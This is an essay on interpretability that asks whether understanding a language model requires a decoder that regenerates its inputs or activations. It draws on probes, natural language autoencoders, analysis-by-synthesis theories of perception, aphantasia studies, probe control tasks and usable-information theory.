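# Whether understanding a model requires a decoder that can regenerate its inputs

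## Probes, decoders and the claim at issue

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. The field exists because the people who train a large language model decide how it learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. A trained network is a very large collection of unlabeled numbers. Researchers read its internal state with two kinds of tool. A probe answers one fixed question about the state, such as whether the text the network is processing is about food. A decoder produces something from the state, such as the text itself.

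A decoder seems better than a probe because its output is richer and nobody has to know in advance what to ask. These advantages can lead people to a much stronger claim, that they do not understand a network until they have a decoder that can regenerate what its states encode. Whether that claim is right depends on what the decoder regenerates and what counts as understanding, and people who argue about it often specify neither.

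### Activations, layers and token positions

Suppose a language model processes a short recipe: "Melt the butter, stir in the flour, then slowly add the milk." Call it the target model, since it is the one somebody wants to understand. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and each token has a numbered position in the sequence. At every position the model keeps a vector, a list of numbers that usually runs into the thousands. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, an attention module and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each part adds its output to the vector it receives. Leaving out some rescaling steps, one layer does this:

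h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention brings in information from other positions (earlier ones, in an ordinary language model), and the MLP works on each position separately. By the middle layers, the vector at the final full stop can therefore carry information about butter, flour and milk. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into probabilities for the next token.

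An activation, written h, is one of these vectors, at one layer and one position. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a public introduction to one method of reading activations, describes them as "long lists of numbers" that come between the words going in and the words coming out. The recipe is about fifteen tokens long, so a single pass through a model with forty layers produces some 600 activations, and any claim about what the model represents is a claim about some of them. In the recipe example, h is the activation at the final full stop in a middle layer.

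### One activation, two readers

To build a food probe, a researcher collects a few thousand texts, labels each one as about food or not, runs them all through the target model and saves the activation from the same layer each time. The researcher then fits a small classifier to the pairs. In the form that Barez and colleagues give, a simple probe computes

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

For a yes-or-no question, W holds one weight for each entry of h, b is a constant, and g converts the total into a probability. We fit the probe by adjusting W and b until ŷ agrees with the labels. Given the recipe's activation, the probe might return a 0.98 probability that the text is about food. If it does about as well on texts outside its training set, food is decodable from these activations, though the target model may or may not use that information.

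The probe outputs a single number, which leaves out whatever else h holds. *InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) objects that a researcher using a probe must decide beforehand what to look for. A food probe, for example, will not show that h also carries the order of the steps or marks the text as part of a children's story.

Huang and colleagues instead trained a decoder, a second language model that receives h and generates texts. The relevant texts are those that produce an activation close to h when run through the target model. On this account, the information in an activation is "embodied by the subset of inputs that give rise to similar activations". If an activation encodes only the fact that the subject of the sentence is John, then "John is on leave today" and "John has a cute dog" will give the same vector, and a person can infer the content from what the sentences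 share. For the recipe, such a decoder might produce "Melt the butter, whisk in the flour, then pour in the milk", along with several similar texts. If all of them describe white sauces and only the verbs vary, h encodes the dish but not the exact wording.

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, fit probes and several other methods into a common scheme, in which an encoder turns an activation into features that a person can read and a decoder turns the features back into an activation. Sparse autoencoders, which rebuild an activation from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary, come with both parts, while a probe comes with only the encoder. Researchers can design a decoder for a probe, but they do not strictly need one, and a food score alone could never determine the thousands of numbers in h.

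The terms here are easy to confuse. A property is "decodable" if a probe can predict it, even if no decoder exists for it. *Beyond Decodability* (May 2026) uses "decoding probe" for an ordinary probe, which predicts properties from the activation, and "encoding probe" for a model that predicts the activation from properties. The encoding probe is therefore the one that regenerates something.

The claim at issue concerns decoders that can regenerate a model's inputs. The word "decoder" also appears in "decoder-only transformer", the name of an architecture that many language models use.

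### What a decoder can regenerate

A decoder may try to recover the input, written x, which here is the text of the recipe. Anyone can check the result by comparing it with the original text. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that recovers the exact text from a layer's activations. Huang and colleagues instead look for the whole set of texts that the model treats alike.

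A decoder may instead try to rebuild the activation, h. In a natural language autoencoder, one language model describes h in words and another rebuilds h from those words alone. Anthropic counts a description as good if the rebuilt vector is accurate.

The target may instead be the model's behaviour, meaning how it continues the recipe ("Simmer until thick") and what it does with other recipes. Barez and colleagues describe such work on circuits, where researchers look for a minimal set of network components that can reproduce the model's performance on a task.

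Anyone who has the target model and the exact x can run the model to get h and the output, so recovering the input is the strongest result in terms of information. It may be the least useful result for an overseer, who usually has x already. Word-for-word recovery shows that h has kept the text, but not what the later layers do with it. Recovering h is not enough to determine behaviour either, because the later layers also use activations at other positions, and a reconstructed h can be close to the original but lack a small component on which the next token depends.

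*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) applies to neural networks a philosophical distinction between the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal state that carries information, and its content, which is what the information is about. The activation h is a vehicle, and its content might be that there is melted butter in the pan. A decoder that rebuilds h copies the vehicle. A decoder that recovers x returns the text that produced the vehicle, and a person still has to work out the content. A description in words states a content, but a natural language autoencoder is trained on how accurately it reconstructs the vehicle.

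Arguments often move from one target to another, a step that may well be sound in a given case but needs its own argument. In their abstract, Nikolaou and colleagues go from exact recovery of x to "direct implications for transparency, interpretability, and safe deployment". Anthropic subtitled its introduction to natural language autoencoders "Turning Claude's thoughts into text" (Claude is its language model), though the method is optimised to reconstruct h. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) are more careful in the technical paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, where they note that nothing in the objective forces the text to be readable or to be related in meaning to h. Huang and colleagues also go from sets of inputs to the algorithm that a network runs, but they treat the decoder's output as a source of hypotheses,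 which they test with separate causal experiments.

### What "understanding a model" can mean

"Understanding" is just as loose a term. In its most modest sense, it means detecting whether the model's states contain some property, such as food, French or an intention to deceive. In a stronger sense, it means reproducing what a state encodes, including things one had not thought to look for. It can also mean predicting what the model would do if something changed, for example if the recipe called for oil instead of butter, or if somebody altered h in a middle layer.

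James Woodward's interventionist account of explanation, which is influential in the philosophy of science, supports the case for predicting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes the account. C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probabilities of its values, and an explanation has to answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". The encyclopedia's example is the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire. The field's strength is λ/2πε₀r, where λ is the charge density, r the distance from the wire and ε₀ a constant. This formula follows from Coulomb's law and the facts about the wire, which would also yield the field if somebody bent the wire into a loop. The wire's colour is not part of the explanation, because repainting the wire would not change the field. In an older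 example, a man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant, but the pills don't explain this because he would not have become pregnant without them.

Butter could be irrelevant to the recipe's continuation, as the pills are in the man's case. A probe detects butter in h and a decoder outputs "butter", and both are right. But the model might still have continued with "Simmer until thick" if a researcher had removed that part of h. In that case, neither reading explains the continuation. Bhalla and colleagues treat intervention as a fundamental goal of interpretability partly because of a similar gap between the features researchers use to predict a behaviour and the features that let them steer it.

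Machine learning's version of the predictive standard is simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's outputs with the help of an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed two tests. In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and must say what would have to change to produce a different, desired output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, use a variant in which the person predicts the model's output on an altered input.

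Anyone can guess that a model will continue a white sauce recipe with more cooking, so a correct prediction may not depend on the explanation at all. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) therefore scores predictions against those of an observer who has no explanation. This standard is still looser than Woodward's, because a false account of a model's internals can help people predict its outputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) points out that simulatability shifts attention from internal faithfulness, meaning whether the explanation is true of the model's state or computation, to whether the explanation is useful.

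There may be no need to pick one sense of "understanding" for all purposes. Williams and colleagues recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that different aims call for different models of the same system. A company that wants to keep recipes out of a legal database only needs to detect them, while an auditor may have to predict how a model will act once it has access to a bank account.

### The claim as three theses

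The physicist Richard Feynman, who died in 1988, wrote on his last blackboard at Caltech, "What I cannot create, I do not understand." Synthetic biologists often quote the remark, according to Scientific American's *Feynman on Biology*, and OpenAI's *Generative models* gives it as the intuition behind training networks to generate data. Analysis by synthesis, a theory of perception, similarly holds that a perceiver recognises a signal by producing candidates internally and comparing them with it. Taken literally, Feynman's remark makes creating necessary for understanding, but not sufficient. A photocopier can reproduce a page without understanding it. The remark also leaves open what one has to create, so the claim about decoders is better tested as three separate theses.

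The necessity thesis holds that nobody understands a model without a decoder for it. If the decoder's target is behaviour and understanding means predicting, the thesis is close to trivial, because anyone who can predict what a model will do can write out its behaviour. The thesis is substantive when the target is x or h. Evidence against it would be a case where researchers correctly predict how a model responds to changes in its input or internal state, with no means of regenerating x or h.

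The sufficiency thesis holds that a working decoder, one that regenerates its target accurately, is enough for understanding. Here too behaviour is the less interesting target, since a duplicate of the target model regenerates all of its behaviour without explaining any of it. A decoder would count against the thesis if it recovered x or h accurately but the account people took from it was false of the model or did not help predict it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this fault is built into the reconstruction test. The fault can be hard to establish. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a forum post, considers a description that is about dogs when the text is a baking recipe. Its authors call the description implausible but do not call it false, because they cannot rule out that it is true of the underlying computation.

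The oversight thesis is that decoders give stronger oversight than probes to the people who must judge whether a model is safe to use. It could be true even if the other two theses are false, since a decoder that falls well short of explaining a model might still reveal a problem that nobody had thought to train a probe for. A fair comparison on the same oversight task would count against the thesis if probes, or a careful reader with only the input text, caught as many problems as the decoder did.

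## Analysis by synthesis: whether perceiving requires generating

The idea that understanding a thing requires being able to produce it has its longest scientific history in the study of perception, where its main form is analysis by synthesis. If people cannot perceive without generating, that is at least an encouraging precedent for the claim that understanding a model requires a decoder that can regenerate its inputs.

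### From Helmholtz to the 2000s

The nineteenth-century German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz described seeing as unconscious inference. Many different scenes can cast the same pattern of light on the retina, so the mind has to infer which scene produced it. In *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?*, Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues (2024) quote Helmholtz writing in 1867 that we imagine those objects that "would have to be there in order to produce the same impression". They call this notion radical because it makes perception a kind of imagery.

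From 1959 on, Morris Halle and Kenneth Stevens published a model of speech recognition that turned the idea into a procedure. *Analysis by Synthesis* (Bever and Poeppel, 2010) reviews the model's history and gives an example from casual American speech. The words "pander" and "panter" (someone who pants) lose their n, leaving only a nasal quality in the vowel, and the d and the t become the same quick tap of the tongue. The words then differ only in their first vowel, which is longer in "pander". A listener who learned a special rule for this pair (a long vowel before a tap means d) would need another for "lumber" and "lumper" and another for "linger" and "linker". Six general rules of English pronunciation, applied in order, turn "pander" into what the speaker says. It seems more economical to know those rules and use them to work out how a guessed word would sound.

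Alvin Liberman and colleagues went further in the 1960s with the motor theory of speech perception, which holds that listeners reconstruct the movements of the speaker's mouth. Halle and Stevens had not required this, as they thought the listener could match two abstract representations internally.

The psychologist Ulric Neisser generalised the idea in *Cognitive Psychology* (1967), writing that "seeing, hearing, and remembering are all acts of reconstruction". The book drew attention as a challenge to behaviourism, but few people developed analysis by synthesis any further, and Neisser turned to other topics. Speech engineers meanwhile adopted statistical methods that used little knowledge of language. Interest revived with Bayesian models of perception. *Vision as Bayesian inference* (Yuille and Kersten, 2006) argued for analysis by synthesis in vision, and Bever and Poeppel did the same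 for language in 2010.

### The loop

Yuille and Kersten explain the procedure with a picture of letters, bars and letter fragments. Suppose one of the shapes is an F.

The first step is a quick bottom-up guess. An edge detector finds the edges and groups them into segments, which suggest an E, an F or a set of parallel bars. Each suggestion has a strength.

The system then uses its model of each letter to generate what the image should contain if that letter were there. In the third step, it compares these predictions with the image. An E would need a bottom stroke that the image lacks, and a set of parallel bars would leave the upright unexplained, while the F accounts for nearly everything. Finally, the system keeps the F. If nothing had fitted well, it would have adjusted its best candidate and repeated the process until the error was small.

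The loop has to correct more with photographs, because quick guesses about them are often wrong. In one of Yuille and Kersten's examples, a face detector responds to a patch of tree bark. The system tries to explain the patch with its generative model of faces, finds that a tree explains it better, and rejects the face. Statisticians call this explaining away, because one cause removes the need for another.

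The algorithm behind the example is a random search over interpretations. An interpretation W is a list of image regions, each with a type (face, letter, texture, shading) and parameters. At each step the algorithm proposes a change from W to W′, such as adding a region, deleting one or shifting a boundary. The fast detectors determine the probability of proposing the change, q(W, W′), and the generative models determine the probability of accepting it, α(W, W′). This design guarantees that, over a long enough run, the fraction of time the algorithm spends on each interpretation is close to that interpretation's probability given the image.

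### The Bayesian form

Underneath the loop is a formula for the probability of a source s given a signal x:

p(s|x) ∝ p(x|s) p(s)

The prior, p(s), is how likely the source s was before the signal x arrived. The likelihood, p(x|s), is how probable x would be if s had produced it. Multiplying the two for each candidate source and dividing by the sum over all candidates gives the posterior, p(s|x).

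Suppose a listener hears a word that begins with b and ends with t, with a vowel somewhere between those of "bet" and "bat". In this invented example, the speaker produces such a vowel 60% of the time when saying "bet" and 20% of the time when saying "bat". The sentence so far is "The cricketer picked up the", so the listener gives "bat" a prior of 0.9 and "bet" 0.1. Multiplying each prior by the probability of the vowel gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for "bat" and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for "bet". Dividing by their sum, 0.24, gives "bat" a probability of 0.75. With equal priors, the same sound would have given "bet" a probability of 0.75.

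The likelihoods can shift too. In a 1957 experiment that Bever and Poeppel describe, Peter Ladefoged and Donald Broadbent played people an artificial b-vowel-t syllable after the phrase "please say what this word is". They varied the resonances of the phrase, as if speakers with differently shaped vocal tracts had said it. Listeners heard the same syllable as different words depending on which version of the phrase came before it. In the example, a new voice might swap the likelihoods to 0.2 for "bet" and 0.6 for "bat", which would make "bat" more probable even at equal priors.

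The listener can do this arithmetic without generating a sound, because the numbers 0.6 and 0.2 could come from memory. The listener could also get them by synthesis, which means producing what "bat" would sound like in this voice and measuring how far the actual sound is from it.

In statistics, a discriminative model directly learns p(s|x), the probability of sources s given signals x, while a generative model represents how sources and signals occur together, usually as p(x|s) and p(s). Peters and colleagues warn that a generative model in this sense may never generate anything, because it may only assign probabilities to the signals it receives.

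### The argument for necessity

One can assemble the case for necessity from these writings as follows:

1. A signal does not determine its cause.
2. To choose among possible causes, a perceiver must use knowledge of how causes produce signals.
3. Causes combine in unlimited ways, so a perceiver cannot have a stored response for every signal.
4. The only way to apply the knowledge to a new combination is to generate the signal that a candidate would produce and compare it with the real one.
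5. Therefore, perceiving requires generating.

Few people dispute the first premise. Good examples support the third. People can make out the shape of an object under a cloth, though they see none of its surfaces, and they understand sentences that nobody has said before. The second is plausible if "use" includes knowledge that training has built into a network's connections. But on that loose reading it doesn't support the fourth premise, which is the weakest part of the argument.

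The natural defenders of analysis by synthesis do not assert premise 4. Yuille and Kersten write that analysis by synthesis "is not necessarily required for Bayesian inference", and cite work on detecting hands as a counterexample. They favour synthesis on practical grounds, because small patches of an image are highly ambiguous and whole objects rarely are, so guesses about objects can help interpret the patches. Bever and Poeppel likewise admit that one can always recast the motor theory as a bottom-up theory by assuming enough filters. They think the evidence favours a constructive theory, but they do not claim that such a theory is logically necessary.

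The speed of perception is an obvious difficulty. People can extract the gist of a picture shown for 50 milliseconds or less, in some studies only 13, before another image masks it. They can classify pictures within 150 to 200 milliseconds, which leaves little time for signals to travel back and forth. Physiological evidence also suggests that masking blocks the return signals from higher to lower visual areas but spares the forward ones. Yuille and Kersten reply that when the bottom-up guess is strong, a person may have the percept before any checking has begun. This is a reasonable defence of their theory of vision, but it implies that perception doesn't always require synthesis.

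The evidence on speed is less one-sided for harder images. Peters and colleagues report that people take longer over difficult images, whereas a simple one-pass network takes the same time over all of them. Studies of fast recognition have also used clear, high-contrast images, for which both theories predict quick answers. But the models that best match primates' accuracy and reaction times, even on difficult images, are discriminative, though many have internal loops.

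Feedforward networks, in which signals only go forward, are an objection in themselves because they recognise objects so well. Their early layers predict activity in early visual areas, and their deep layers predict activity in later ones. They do less well where premise 3 would lead one to expect trouble. Peters and colleagues cite a 2023 benchmark of unfamiliar 3D objects on which people who had seen an object once recognised it through blur, rotation and missing pixels better than any of the networks tested. For objects under cloth, another 2023 study found that a hybrid model matched human judgements better than a purely discriminative or a purely generative one. (Classifiers in machine learning show a similar contrast, with complications of their own.)

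Networks that learn to invert a generative model in a single pass are a harder case for premise 4. An early example is the Helmholtz machine, which Peter Dayan, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced in 1995. It has one network that produces signals from causes and another that infers causes from signals. In part of the training, the first network generates causes and then signals from them, and the second learns to recover those causes from the signals. After training, the second network can work without the first. Yuille and Kersten mention the machine as an illustration of how a system could learn both parts, though at the time researchers had applied it only to simple images. Ilker Yildirim, Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues later did something similar for faces, using a graphics program as the generator and training a network to infer the program's settings from a picture. This approach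 is called amortised inference because the system learns the inversion once, in training, instead of working it out anew for each input.

Such a perceiver needs to generate only while it learns, and perhaps not even then. Peters and colleagues imagine two linear models with identical weights, one fitted directly to examples and the other derived by inverting a generative model. Both give the same outputs by the same steps, so inspecting the weights could not show which one came from the generative model.

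### Recognising without picturing, comprehending without speaking

Evidence from people who lack the ability to generate might settle whether human perception requires it. Aphantasia, the inability to form mental pictures at will, looks like the right kind of case. In *Behavioral and Neural Signatures of Visual Imagery Vividness Extremes*, Milton, Fulford and colleagues (2021) compared 24 people with aphantasia, 20 with ordinary imagery and 25 with exceptionally vivid imagery, grouped by questionnaire. In one task, people imagined a beach, a museum and a street market and described each in as much detail as they could. The aphantasia group scored far below the controls, partly because the score included people's own ratings of how much they could see. In another task, which was to pick the famous face out of four similar ones, the aphantasia group averaged 14.21 out of 15 and the controls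 averaged 14.40.

Both groups scored so close to the maximum on the face test that it could hardly have revealed a small deficit. But they didn't differ significantly on a harder test of memory for faces either (42.79 against 43.35 out of 50). The aphantasia group rated their everyday ability to recognise faces lower than the controls did, so laboratory tests may be missing a difference.

Bainbridge, Pounder and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Aphantasia through drawing*, had people generate images by drawing them. Sixty-one people with aphantasia and 52 controls studied three photographs of rooms for ten seconds each and then drew them from memory. Later they copied the same photographs while looking at them, and 2,795 people online scored the drawings. From memory, the aphantasia group drew fewer objects and used less colour, but they placed the objects as accurately as the controls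 did and made fewer errors. The two groups' copies did not differ, so the aphantasia group's difficulty was with recall rather than with seeing the rooms or drawing.

People with aphantasia evidently perceive things they cannot picture, but it is less clear that they cannot generate them. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* describes a study by Liu and Bartolomeo in which people judged imagined things, for instance whether a beaver or a fox is longer. Those with aphantasia were as accurate as everyone else but slower, except on questions about space. Liu and Bartolomeo suggest that they generate images without being conscious of them. *Working memory signals in early visual cortex* lends this some support, as it reports reconstructing a remembered picture from brain activity equally well in people with strong and weak imagery.

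People can also do well on an "imagery task" by using a different method. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* describes MX, a man who suddenly became unable to imagine even his wife's face. On a test of mental rotation, ordinary people take longer the greater the angle between two objects, as if they were turning one of them in their heads. MX was just as accurate, but his times barely changed for most angles. He said he compared the angles between the objects. Accuracy on such a task is therefore poor evidence that someone has used imagery, conscious or unconscious.

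Aphantasia is evidence against the claim that recognition needs conscious imagery, but few defenders of analysis by synthesis have made that claim. Peters and colleagues describe a version in which vision relies on a generative model and imagery is just a by-product. Aphantasia is not evidence against that version, and it is hard to say what kind of patient would provide such evidence.

Speech perception, too, can occur without the ability to speak. In 1962 the linguist Eric Lenneberg reported on an eight-year-old boy who had never been able to speak because of a motor disorder present from birth, but who understood spoken English. In 1975 Patricia Kuhl and James Miller trained chinchillas to respond differently to syllables beginning with t and with d, then played them artificial syllables in between. The chinchillas placed the boundary at about the same point as English speakers, though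 they can't produce either sound. Both findings pose a problem for the motor theory, at least if it requires listeners to be able to make the movements of speech. They do not refute Halle and Stevens, who proposed a comparison between abstract representations that doesn't require the ability to speak.

### Generating without understanding

The opposite dissociation, producing something without understanding it, bears on the sufficiency thesis. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) opens with Feynman's remark and argues that it does not apply to AI models. On 13 language datasets, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people either wrote an answer or chose the right one from a list. On 10 of the 13, at least one model beat people at writing but lost to them at choosing. Success at choosing depended heavily on how difficult the alternatives were. On a summarisation task, GPT-4 always chose correctly when the wrong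 summaries were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

The authors also questioned models about their own output. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years sketching designs for a house, then answered that the friends had sketched only one design. Here the authors assumed, without testing it, that people could answer such questions about their own stories. The image experiments are weaker evidence because Midjourney made the pictures and other systems had to understand them, so those systems' mistakes do not show much about Midjourney's own understanding.

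These are old models, and later results are more mixed. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that seven models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time but often failed to use them. The failures included both generating and classifying examples, so the divide was between stating a definition and applying it. In *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 646 questions that a model could answer either in words or with a picture. Unlike in the 2023 study, models mostly did better at understanding than at generating. On questions of world knowledge, GPT-Image-1 was right 95.91% of the time in words and 68.03% in pictures. Wang and colleagues did not test people, so their study does not replicate the 2023 one, but it does suggest that which ability is stronger depends on the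 task and the medium. They also found that teaching a model a fact in one medium often had little effect on its performance in the other.

*UniG2U-Bench* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether generating helps models understand by having them draw before they answer. It used about 3,000 questions and more than 30 models, and compared models that can draw with the models they were built from, which cannot. Drawing first usually lowered accuracy, often because a mistake in the picture led to a mistake in the answer, but it helped with some spatial problems, visual illusions and puzzles that take several rounds. *Reversing the Flow* (2026), which also has models treat their own drawings as evidence, found that models could make plausible pictures but were poor at deciding what would be useful to draw.

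These results are evidence against a general rule that generating improves understanding, but they don't quite test analysis by synthesis. The central step in the procedure Halle and Stevens proposed is to compare what was generated with the original input and correct it. A model that draws once and then answers skips that step.

### A joint position on vision

Peters and colleagues wrote their paper as a collaboration between opponents, with roughly half of the thirteen authors from the discriminative side of the debate and half from the generative side. They conclude that primate vision "may employ a hybrid algorithm", and that most of the evidence each side cites is open to the other's interpretation.

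Partly hidden objects are a typical case. Cells in the monkey's primary visual cortex respond as if to the hidden part, slightly later than they would if it were visible. The generative explanation is that higher areas have inferred the whole object and sent the inference back. The discriminative explanation is that connections between neighbouring edge detectors have learned that lines tend to continue. People sometimes see completions that follow simple symmetry and contradict what they know about the object, which one would not expect of an ideal Bayesian observer.

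In the hybrid that Peters and colleagues describe most fully, a fast forward pass produces a first interpretation, and slower generative steps refine it when the scene is unfamiliar, dim or partly hidden, or when a mistake would have serious consequences. If this is right, perceivers generate only when they need to, and most everyday recognition happens without generation.

Peters and colleagues want experiments that compare all three kinds of model. Researchers would build the stimuli with graphics programs, which would let them produce unlimited naturalistic scenes, know exactly what is in each one, and introduce kinds of scene new to both the subjects and the models. They would judge models on how well they do the task and how closely they match primates' behaviour and brain activity from moment to moment. Peters and colleagues recommend recording from at least two visual areas at once,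 at high speed, because different algorithms can reach the same final state. They favour ambiguous pictures and mental imagery, where the incoming signal explains least of the brain's activity.

They also propose a trial run on artificial networks. Researchers would build some networks on discriminative principles and others on generative ones, then use observation and experiment to try to tell which is which. It is not obvious that they would succeed, even with access to every unit.

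### From the perceiver to the person explaining it

In analysis by synthesis, the perceiver uses its own generator to infer what in the world produced a signal. A researcher trying to explain a language model, by contrast, usually already has the text, can record the activations, and wants to know why the model responds as it does. If perceiving required generating, a model that perceives would have to contain a generator, and a full explanation of the model would have to describe it. But that would not mean the researcher needs a second generator to turn the model's activations back into text.

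Vision scientists usually test a candidate model by showing it a picture and comparing its predictions of how neurons or people will respond with their actual responses. Some also reconstruct pictures from brain activity, but that is not the usual test of a theory of vision. Peters and colleagues point out that their rehearsal on artificial networks would itself be a kind of inference with a generative model, with the researchers as the perceivers. The researchers would generate the activity and behaviour that a supposed mechanism would produce. By analogy, an interpreter of language models would need a mechanism that reproduces the model's responses to the white sauce recipe and its variants, and a decoder that returns the recipe does not provide one.

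## What a probe shows when it succeeds

A probe does not supply a mechanism either, and it does not regenerate the input. For a yes-or-no property, the W in the probe's formula, ŷ = g(Wh + b), is a single row of weights, w. The probe measures how far the activation h extends in the direction of w and checks whether the result passes a threshold.

Suppose the food probe correctly classifies 97% of texts outside its training set. This shows that a linear probe can predict from h whether similar texts are about food. It doesn't show that the target model has a concept of food or uses one. A low score would show even less, since h might encode the property in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

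### Control tasks

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may have learned to do the task instead of finding the answer in h. For example, many English words are nearly always the same part of speech, so a probe that can tell which word it has been given could memorise a tag for each.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much memorising a probe can do. They took activations from ELMo, an early language model, and trained probes to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had. They then made up a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeping that tag wherever the word occurred. "Butter" might be an adverb in every sentence. No rule of English could help with this, so a probe would have to learn the tags word by word. The gap between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

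selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was about as accurate on the real tags, but could have reached most of that accuracy by memorising. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to identify the word.

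Low selectivity is a reason to doubt a probe's result, but it doesn't prove that the probe has memorised anything. Two papers also question the control task itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task doesn't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the ideal solution is a lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random tags can only be due to the probe. Its own method got 74.48% of them right, which would make it the least selective probe in the study, though another experiment in the study pointed the opposite way.

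*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with a score that penalizes both the probe's errors and its complexity. This score stayed stable across ten probe settings, while accuracy did not. The choice of control may matter less than having one, since *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found that selectivity and a rival criterion largely agreed when compared on part-of-speech tagging in English, French and Spanish.

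### How much information a given reader can use

Hewitt and Liang also point out that a powerful enough probe, with enough data, can learn any task from an activation that has lost nothing of its input. The question "How much does h contain about food?" therefore has no useful answer until somebody says who is reading. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the reader into the definition:

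I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

Here V is the set of predictors the reader may use, such as all linear probes. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average surprise any of them can achieve in predicting Y from X, where surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the correct answer. H_V(Y|∅) is the same quantity for a reader who doesn't see X. The difference, V-information, is how much seeing X lowers this surprise.

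Suppose half the texts are about food. Without h, the reader's best prediction is always 0.5, for a surprise of 1 bit. If the best linear probe always gives the right answer a probability of 0.98, its surprise is −log₂ 0.98, or about 0.03 bits. So h gives linear readers about 0.97 bits of information about whether a text is about food. When V contains linear regressions and Y is a vector, V-information becomes a rescaled version of R², the fraction of variance explained.

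If V contains every possible function, V-information becomes Shannon's mutual information, which is of little use for comparing the layers of a network. Each layer's activations are computed from the text, and computation can't add information about the text's topic, so no layer can contain more information about food than the text does. If the activations also determine the text exactly, as Nikolaou and colleagues argue, then the second layer and the fortieth both contain as much information about food, or sarcasm, as the text itself.

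Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computation could recover the original, so the two versions contain the same Shannon information. But a person who wants to know the sender's plans would much prefer the original. Decryption creates information that this reader can use, and the layers of a network can do something similar for a linear probe. A probe's success therefore shows that the network has put the property into an accessible form.

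The same reasoning applies to decoders. A decoder that is itself a large language model is very powerful and may extract information from h that the target model's own later layers cannot.

### Why such a weak reader does so well

Linear probes work surprisingly often, given that the networks they read are deep and nonlinear. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) attributes their success to the architecture. Parts of a transformer read the activation through fixed linear maps, including the map that turns the last activation into scores for the next token. Suppose such a map reads a feature from the activation h as wᵀh. If two contexts require the same value of that feature, their activations must agree along w and can differ only in directions perpendicular to it. Since w is part of the model's weights, it is the same in every context, and a linear probe can find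 it.

This follows almost immediately from the assumption that the network reads the feature linearly, so the question is how often networks do that. Saurez and colleagues tested the idea by training a two-layer transformer to do division modulo 97, with a nonlinear output layer in place of the usual linear one. The model got about 95% of the answers right, while a linear probe on the same activations got only about 20%. In some training runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, as ordinary transformers are known to do, and in those runs the linear probe also succeeded.

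The experiment is evidence against a rival explanation by Jiang and colleagues (2024), at least if that explanation implies that training alone makes representations linear, whatever the architecture. But the experiment used a toy model, and training and architecture may both contribute in large models.

Linear probes miss some things. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) added terms that multiply entries of the activation together. On some models, this improved accuracy by up to 10% for particular categories of harmful prompt.

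### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

A layer can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads. To find out whether the model uses a property, researchers have to intervene. Barez and colleagues describe amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021. It removes from h whatever lies along the probe's direction:

h̃ = h − (hᵀw / ‖w‖²) w

If h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), then h̃ is (0, 4). A new probe may still find the property in another direction, so researchers usually fit a probe and remove its direction several times. Then they let the model continue from h̃. If removing "butter" makes the model worse at continuing the white sauce recipe, that information was probably contributing to the model's predictions.

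If erasing the information about butter doesn't change the model's behaviour, one can't conclude that the model ignores butter, because the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere or reach the same answer another way. A change in behaviour can also mislead, since the erasure may have damaged something besides that information.

Activation patching inserts information rather than removing it. A researcher records the component of h along the food probe's direction while the model reads the recipe, then substitutes it for the same component while the model reads about tax law. If the continuation shifts towards cooking, the model can use what the probe found. The result may depend on which layer and position the researcher chooses.

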